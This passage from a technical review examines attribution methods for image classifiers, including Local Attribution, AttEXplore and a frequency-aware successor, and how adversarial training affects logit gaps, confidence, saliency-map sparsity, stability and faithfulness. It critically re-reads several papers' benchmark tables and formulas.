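Zhu and colleagues' pseudocode does use that gradient. But it moves the pixels away from the wrong class, while the formula moves them toward it, so at least one of the two versions contains an error. Zhu and colleagues don't say which version produced their results.

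### The evidence for Local Attribution

Zhu and colleagues compared Local Attribution with eleven other methods, using 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. The table shows their results for Inception-v3. Guided Integrated Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that adapts its path to reduce noise. The last column uses the scoring code of earlier papers, which ranked the values in each colour channel separately. Zhu and colleagues consider that a mistake and rank all values together.

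| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion, earlier code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Attribution | 0.544 | 0.074 | 0.646 |
| AttEXplore | 0.443 | 0.081 | 0.619 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.404 | 0.087 | 0.572 |
| MFABA | 0.323 | 0.099 | 0.538 |
| Gradient map | 0.312 | 0.102 | 0.533 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.205 | 0.094 | 0.484 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.187 | 0.037 | 0.389 |
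| Integrated Gradients | 0.109 | 0.045 | 0.321 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.106 | 0.039 | 0.319 |

Local Attribution had the best insertion score on all four networks, but its lead depends on the scoring code. With the earlier code, its lead over AttEXplore on Inception-v3 shrinks from 0.101 to 0.028, and AttEXplore scores slightly higher on VGG16, at 0.443 against 0.437.

The ranking by deletion score, where lower is better, is quite different. SmoothGrad and the two versions of Integrated Gradients in the table do best, and Local Attribution's score is almost twice that of Guided Integrated Gradients. Zhu and colleagues give insertion more weight because they think deletion provides little information once the important features are gone. But insertion tends to favour spread-out maps, so the attack-based methods may score higher partly because their maps are spread out.

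Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. Adversarial Gradient Integration's insertion score on Inception-v3 is 0.561 in its own paper, 0.463 in the MFABA paper, 0.424 in the AttEXplore paper and 0.404 here. This range is wider than Local Attribution's lead.

In an ablation by Zhu and colleagues, using only untargeted steps gave a higher insertion score than using only targeted steps on the networks they tested, and the deletion scores were similar. If neglecting the other classes seriously damaged a map, we would expect targeted steps to have the higher insertion score. Adding targeted steps to untargeted ones may still help, but the result makes the neglect argument a weak explanation for the method's success.

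The test may also fail to measure what targeted steps are supposed to add. Both scores record only the probability of the originally predicted class, so they don't show which other classes became more or less likely. A map that correctly showed what separates "dog" from "horse" wouldn't score higher for it. It would be fairer to judge targeted steps by tracking the probabilities of both classes, as Wang and Wang did in their test with bird photos.

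### A successor from 2025

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, extend AttEXplore by treating coarse shapes (low frequencies) and fine details (high frequencies) separately. For each image, they set the boundary at the frequency below which 90% of the image's energy lies. They weight the randomly altered low frequencies by $\alpha$ and the high ones by $1-\alpha$. The path is otherwise much like AttEXplore's and is still untargeted.

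They report an average gain of 13% in the insertion score over AttEXplore. But they made eleven maps per image, with $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and kept the highest insertion score and the lowest deletion score. The two could come from different maps of the same image, and choosing the best of eleven results raises almost any score. Their own figures for fixed settings allow a fairer comparison:

| Network | AttEXplore | Best fixed $\alpha$ | Best $\alpha$ for each image |
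|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.424 | 0.422 | 0.480 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.349 | 0.325 | 0.390 |
| VGG-16 | 0.288 | 0.280 | 0.329 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.574 |

With one setting for all images, the new method does worse than AttEXplore on the first three networks, even though the table uses the best setting for each network. It shows a clear gain only on MaxViT-T, which combines convolutions with a transformer's attention. The best setting for MaxViT-T gives most of the weight to the high frequencies.

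## What adversarial training does to scores and maps

Adversarial training fits a network to attacked images instead of clean ones. For each training image, the developer looks for the perturbation within a limit that raises the loss most, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the result:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

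We call adversarially trained networks "robust" and networks trained only on clean images "ordinary." The two kinds produce different class scores and attribution maps even on clean images.

### Smaller logits and smaller gaps

Seguin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 both normally and adversarially. The ordinary version classified 94.5% of clean test images correctly but none under attack. The robust version, trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255, reached 74.0% on clean images and 41.5% under attack. Its highest logit was lower on average than the ordinary version's. The gap between its two highest logits, which is the margin when the image is clean, was often close to zero and rarely above five.

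A small gap looks like an invitation to an attacker, but it also matters how fast the pixels can change it. To first order, a perturbation with max norm $\epsilon$ can reduce the original class's lead over class $k$ by at most

$$\epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial x_i}-\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Suppose an ordinary network has a gap of 10 and this sum is 1,000. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker can reduce the gap by about 31, far more than the 10 needed to change the answer. In a robust network with a gap of 2 and a sum of 30, the gap shrinks by at most 0.94, so the answer doesn't change.

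In the robust network, attacks were much more likely to fail on images with large gaps. In the ordinary network, every attack succeeded regardless of the gap's size.

Seguin and colleagues also derive how an attack changes the gap. They start from the first-order rule for a small step along the loss gradient and estimate the network's derivatives by fitting a linear map from the training images to their logits. For $K$ classes and a step of length $\epsilon$, the expected change in the gap of a correctly classified image is

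$$-\frac{\epsilon}{K-1}\sum_n\Omega_n\Big[K\sum_j z_j(x_n)^2-\Big(\sum_j z_j(x_n)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The outer sum is over the training images $x_n$, and the factors $\Omega_n$ are never negative. The bracket can't be negative either, because the square of a sum of $K$ numbers is at most $K$ times the sum of their squares. So the attack either shrinks the gap or leaves it unchanged.

To see how much it shrinks, they replace the real logits with simpler ones that have the same highest value and otherwise minimise the loss. For a correctly classified image, all the lower logits are then equal, and the bracket is $K-1$ times the square of the gap between the highest logit and the others. With logits of 5, 2 and 2, for example, it is $3\cdot 33-81=18$, which equals $2\cdot 3^2$. Doubling every gap would therefore make attacks four times as damaging, which is one reason adversarial training would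 keep the gaps small.

The formula sums over the whole training set, so it applies to comparisons between networks and doesn't contradict the finding that large gaps are safest within the robust network. It is also only a first-order result for a single small step, and Seguin and colleagues assume that the higher-order terms are small.

### What the other classes' logits contribute

Small gaps are easy to produce without any attacked images, for instance by penalising large logits. To find out whether that would be enough, Seguin and colleagues used distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to reproduce the logits of a finished one. The students saw only clean images. Some of them learned from altered logits:

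| Logits the student learned | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The robust network's, unaltered | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Highest logit kept, the rest shuffled among the other classes | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| Highest logit kept, the rest shuffled, mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| The robust network's values in the ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

The student gained much of the robustness from the unaltered logits, although it was never trained on adversarial examples. Keeping the three highest logits in place preserved almost 80% of the student's robustness, and preserving about 99% required keeping seven of the ten.

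The robust network misclassified 19.6% of the training images, and its wrong answers contain information about which classes resemble each other. Surprisingly, replacing them with the correct labels removed almost all the robustness.

This makes the result for the ordinary network's class order harder to interpret. Small gaps weren't sufficient there. But an ordinary network makes few mistakes on its own training images, so using its order probably removed both the informative mistakes and the robust network's ranking of the other classes.

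The logits of robust networks also seem to reflect an image's appearance more closely than those of ordinary networks. When Seguin and colleagues searched for the images with logits most similar to a given image's, the robust network returned images with similar colours and shapes, sometimes from other classes. The ordinary network mostly returned images of the same class that looked quite different.

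### Lower confidence

Smaller gaps mean lower softmax probabilities. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models of the same architectures. The robust models were generally less confident, including on clean images. Under PGD, the ordinary CIFAR models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while the robust models' confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-100, where its ordinary model was more confident in its errors under attack than in its correct answers on clean images.

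The advantage depended on the attack. Against Squares, which makes random changes and uses no gradients, the confidence of ordinary models could be used to detect errors almost as well as that of robust models. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust models overfit to the gradient-based attacks used in their training.

A model's confidence can be too low, as when it is right 90% of the time but reports 60%, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes robust models as under-confident by nature. Unusual confidence can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), dividing the logits of overconfident models by a constant fitted to validation data significantly reduced their measured robustness. Similarly, PGD started to work on Croce and Hein's rescaled CIFAR-10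 network after the same kind of division.

### Why the gradient maps become sparse

Gradient maps of ordinary networks usually look like noise scattered over the whole image. In robust networks, most values are close to zero and the rest often trace the object. The max-norm limit on the perturbation explains at least why most values are close to zero, and a linear classifier can be used to illustrate this.

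Let there be two classes with labels $s=1$ and $s=-1$, a score $w^\top x$, and a loss $g(-s\,w^\top x)$ that never falls as the score moves toward the wrong side. The gradient map of the score is $w$ for every image. The attacker does the most damage by moving each pixel by $-s\epsilon\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$, so, as Chen, Wu and colleagues showed in *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019),

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g\big(-s\,w^\top(x+\delta)\big)=g\Big(-s\,w^\top x+\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Big)$$

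The worst-case loss is the same as the ordinary loss, except that its margin term is increased by the perturbation limit times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Adversarial training therefore penalizes every unit of gradient, whichever part of the input it falls on.

Take an image with four pixels, (2, 1, 1, 1), and two classifiers that both give it a score of 3. The table shows how low an attacker can push the score with a limit of 0.5:

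| Gradient map | Sum of absolute values | Worst score, max-norm limit | Euclidean length | Worst score, Euclidean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Under the max-norm limit, the classifier with the sparse map is safer. Under the Euclidean limit, the one with the spread-out map is.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. They analyse a variant of adversarial training that minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty for how far an attacker could move the score $f$ toward the wrong class. They also include weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As the training set and the network grow, and the attack limit and the weight decay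 shrink at matched rates, the solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it is one that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|+\alpha\,C(f)$$

where $C(f)$ measures the size of the weights needed to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack limit. Penalties on a sum of absolute values are well known for setting many of the values to zero.

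The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, more than two classes or the standard form of adversarial training, which matches the variant only for special losses. But in experiments with deep networks (ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet), adversarial training lowered the average sum of absolute gradients and raised the share of gradient values below a fixed threshold. Even a small perturbation limit, which hardly affected clean accuracy, had these effects.

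Counting the gradient values below a threshold can be a misleading measure of sparsity, because halving every value pushes more of them below the threshold without making the pattern sparser. Lunk and colleagues also used the Hoyer measure, which depends on the ratio of the sum of absolute values to the Euclidean length and ignores the overall scale. It rose too, but not with weight decay alone or with adversarial training under a Euclidean limit, as the four-pixel example would suggest.

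The remaining values outline the object, which sparsity doesn't explain. A likely reason is that the attacker can erase weak evidence. If a background pixel has a typical value of 0.52 in dog photos and 0.48 in cat photos, a perturbation of 0.03 can reverse the difference, so a robust network gains nothing by relying on that pixel. The perturbation is too small to erase strong contrasts, such as the edge of a dark animal against snow. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019) describes the related hypothesis, from earlier work, that people also ignore such small perturbations, so a network that learns to ignore them ends up using features more like the ones people use.

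### Feature-map smoothing and output-based stability

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested whether the sparser maps are also more stable. (This is a different study from the one that introduced PASA.) They compared an ordinary network, a robust one, and a robust one with an extra smoothing block. The block blurs the feature maps $A$ after the first layer or group of layers, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

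$$A+\text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\text{blur}(A)\big)$$

Bhusal and colleagues tested networks on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). To measure the stability of the maps, they added random noise to the input that left the prediction unchanged and compared the structure of the maps before and after. The ordinary networks had the least stable maps on all three datasets. Adversarial training improved stability, and smoothing improved it further, most of all on ImageNette.

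Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the logits:

$$\text{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\big(R(x)-R(x')\big)/R(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,c\big)}$$

The maximum is over nearby images $x'$ with the same predicted class, the division by $R(x)$ is pixel by pixel, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means that the map can change a lot while the logits barely move, so lower is better. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal values and close to 1 if a single pixel has everything. Each cell below gives the ordinary, the robust and the smoothed robust network, in that order:

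| Dataset and method | Gini index | ROS |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient map | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient map | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 |
| ImageNette, gradient map | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 |
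| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 |

Adversarial training made every map sparser and every ROS value worse. Smoothing recovered part of the loss, but in these results never all of it, and on CIFAR-10 gradient maps it recovered almost nothing. (A second table in the study gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for the smoothed CIFAR-10 network, which would put it ahead of the ordinary one.)

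Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps sparser but reduces their output-side stability. But part of this trade-off may come from the measure. Halving all of a network's logits changes neither its predictions nor the relative changes in its gradient maps, but it doubles the ROS because it halves the logit change in the denominator. Robust networks tend to have smaller logits, and their logits also change less when the image changes. Suppose a perturbation causes a relative map change of 6 and a logit change of 3 in an ordinary network, and 3 and 1 in a robust one. The robust network's map changes half as much, yet its ROS is worse, at 3 instead of 2.

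Sparse maps are also at a disadvantage because they have many pixels with values near zero, where a tiny change is large in relative terms. A pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 has a relative change of 9, although the change would be invisible in the picture. The results under input noise are therefore easier to interpret than the ROS values.

The ImageNette results are also a weak test of what robustness does. Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, and the network still classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly.

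### Clearer maps and faithful maps

People prefer the maps of robust networks. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the robust one and 3.33 with smoothing. In a direct comparison, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the most comprehensible and 15% chose the ordinary network's.

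But the students couldn't know which pixels each network had used. A network that relies on thousands of scattered pixels should have a map that looks like noise, and the success of tiny perturbations suggests that ordinary networks respond to such pixels. The clean map of a robust network might be just as faithful as the noisy map of an ordinary one, since each map describes a different network.

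To measure faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues removed the pixels that each map ranked highest, filled them in from their neighbours with some noise, and recorded how far the model's performance fell. A larger fall is better:

| Dataset and method | Ordinary | Robust | Robust with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient map | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
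| CIFAR-10, gradient map | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, gradient map | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training helped in three of the six cases, made no difference in one and hurt slightly in two. Both losses were on Fashion-MNIST, although the maps became sparser there too.

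*Smaller is Better* (2025), which studies image classifiers for vehicles, reports the opposite mismatch between how a map looks and how faithful it is. On the LISA dataset, the gradient maps of an adversarially trained ResNet were noisy, but removing the features they ranked highest reduced its accuracy faster than the same test did for the other networks.

All these comparisons are between different models, which makes removal tests hard to interpret. A robust network might lose accuracy faster because its map is better, because it depends on fewer pixels, or because the smaller gaps between its class scores make its predictions easier to change. Removing pixels in random order from each network would help separate these explanations. Lim and colleagues found better scores on a robust ResNet-50, but their test measured recovery of the original class, so it doesn't show which explanation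 is right either.

Noack and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence that the clearer maps reflect something real. They trained networks on clean images while pushing their gradients to be small and to point in the same direction as a robust network's maps. This improved robustness on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and did so more than penalising only the size of the gradients. Using SmoothGrad to make the target maps smoother helped further, which suggests that the method does more than copy the robust network. Noack and colleagues point out that it isn't a practical defence because it needs a robust network to begin with.

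### Robust attribution regularisation

Instead of hoping that adversarial training will stabilise the maps, a developer can include them in the training objective. Chen and colleagues minimise

$$J(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} S\big(\text{IG}(x,\,x+\delta)\big)$$

where $\text{IG}(x,x+\delta)$ applies Integrated Gradients to the loss, with the clean image as the baseline, and $S$ measures the size of the resulting map. The map shows how much each pixel's change contributed to the rise in the loss.

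The objective reduces to standard adversarial training when $S$ sums the values in the map and $\lambda=1$. Completeness then makes the penalty equal to $J(x+\delta,y)-J(x,y)$, which leaves only the loss on the attacked image. The sum constrains the map weakly because large positive and negative values can cancel. For example, two pixels with contributions of 4 and −3.9 add up to 0.1. Chen and colleagues therefore propose the sum of absolute values, which would be 7.9 here.

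For a linear classifier with a convex loss $g$, the two versions are the same, because the worst perturbation raises the loss at every pixel and no contributions cancel. In deep networks they can differ, and Chen and colleagues report that their method gave more stable maps than adversarial training on four datasets. In their example of a windflower photo, after an attack on the explanation, 0.1% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 for an ordinary network, compared with about 60% for networks trained with their method. They also found that the map penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training ended, so the optimisation may not have worked well. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) adds further penalties to the approach.

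### Interpretability-aware training

Boopathy and colleagues penalise changes in the class activation maps of the original class and of all the other classes, weighting the other classes by their probabilities. They do this because, by their Proposition 1, the prediction can't change if the maps of the original and new class can't change much. Apart from this penalty, the training loss uses only clean images. The penalty uses either the perturbation that changes the maps most or the one that raises the classification loss most.

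They also re-tested robust attribution regularisation. The table shows accuracy under 200-step PGD on 200 test images per dataset. Computing Integrated Gradients took too long for the CIFAR-10 network, so those cells are empty.

| Training | Digits, limit 0.3 | Digits, limit 0.4 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 76.5% | 6.0% |
| Adversarial training | 89.0% | 0% | 72.0% | 17.0% |
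| Robust attribution regularisation | 0.5% | 0% | | |
| Robust attribution regularisation with adversarial loss | 88.0% | 0% | | |
| Map penalty, original class only | 12.5% | 8.0% | 68.5% | 6.5% |
| Map penalty, all classes, attack on the maps | 79.0% | 14.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% |
| Map penalty, all classes, attack on the prediction | 84.5% | 38.5% | 69.0% | 29.0% |
| Map penalty, all classes, attack on the prediction, with adversarial loss | 84.0% | 62.0% | 68.0% | 33.5% |

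Chen and colleagues reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. In this re-test, the network reached that level only when the adversarial loss was included. Without it, the network correctly classified one in 200 attacked digits at the perturbation limit used in training.

Penalizing the other classes' maps as well greatly improved accuracy on attacked digits, as the two-class bound suggests. Accuracy was 12.5% with a penalty on the original class's map alone and 79.0% with a penalty on all classes' maps. At a perturbation limit of 0.4, beyond the 0.3 used in training, the networks with a penalty on all classes kept some accuracy, while adversarial training failed completely.

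The CIFAR-10 comparison is less impressive than it looks because 17.0% is a poor result for adversarial training. The robust ResNet-18 that Seguin and colleagues trained with the same limit reached 41.5% under a stronger pair of attacks, above every network in the table. The accuracies around 30% were also measured on only 200 images, so each has a standard error of about three percentage points.

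Boopathy and colleagues checked whether their defence merely hid useful gradients from the attacker. Accuracy fell as they increased the perturbation limit and the number of attack steps, which is some evidence against this but doesn't rule it out. Results on attacks unlike those in training were mixed. On a small CIFAR-10 network, combining the penalty with an attack on the prediction gave 29.5% accuracy under one type of JPEG-based perturbation, compared with 23.0% for adversarial training. Under Gabor noise, it gave 13.0%, compared with 19.0% for adversarial training.

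Adversarial training also made the maps more stable. Boopathy and colleagues attacked the class activation maps directly and measured the rank correlation between the clean and attacked maps for the correct class. On digits with a limit of 0.3, the correlation was −0.09 for the ordinary network, 0.28 for robust attribution regularisation without the adversarial loss, 0.86 for adversarial training, and 0.91 to 0.92 for the two versions of the all-class penalty without the adversarial loss. Adversarial training alone therefore provided most of the gain over the ordinary network.

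A network could in principle reduce the map penalty without making its predictions more robust by shrinking all its logits, which would shrink its class activation maps in proportion. But the rank correlations don't depend on the scale of the maps, so shrinking alone can't explain the improvement.
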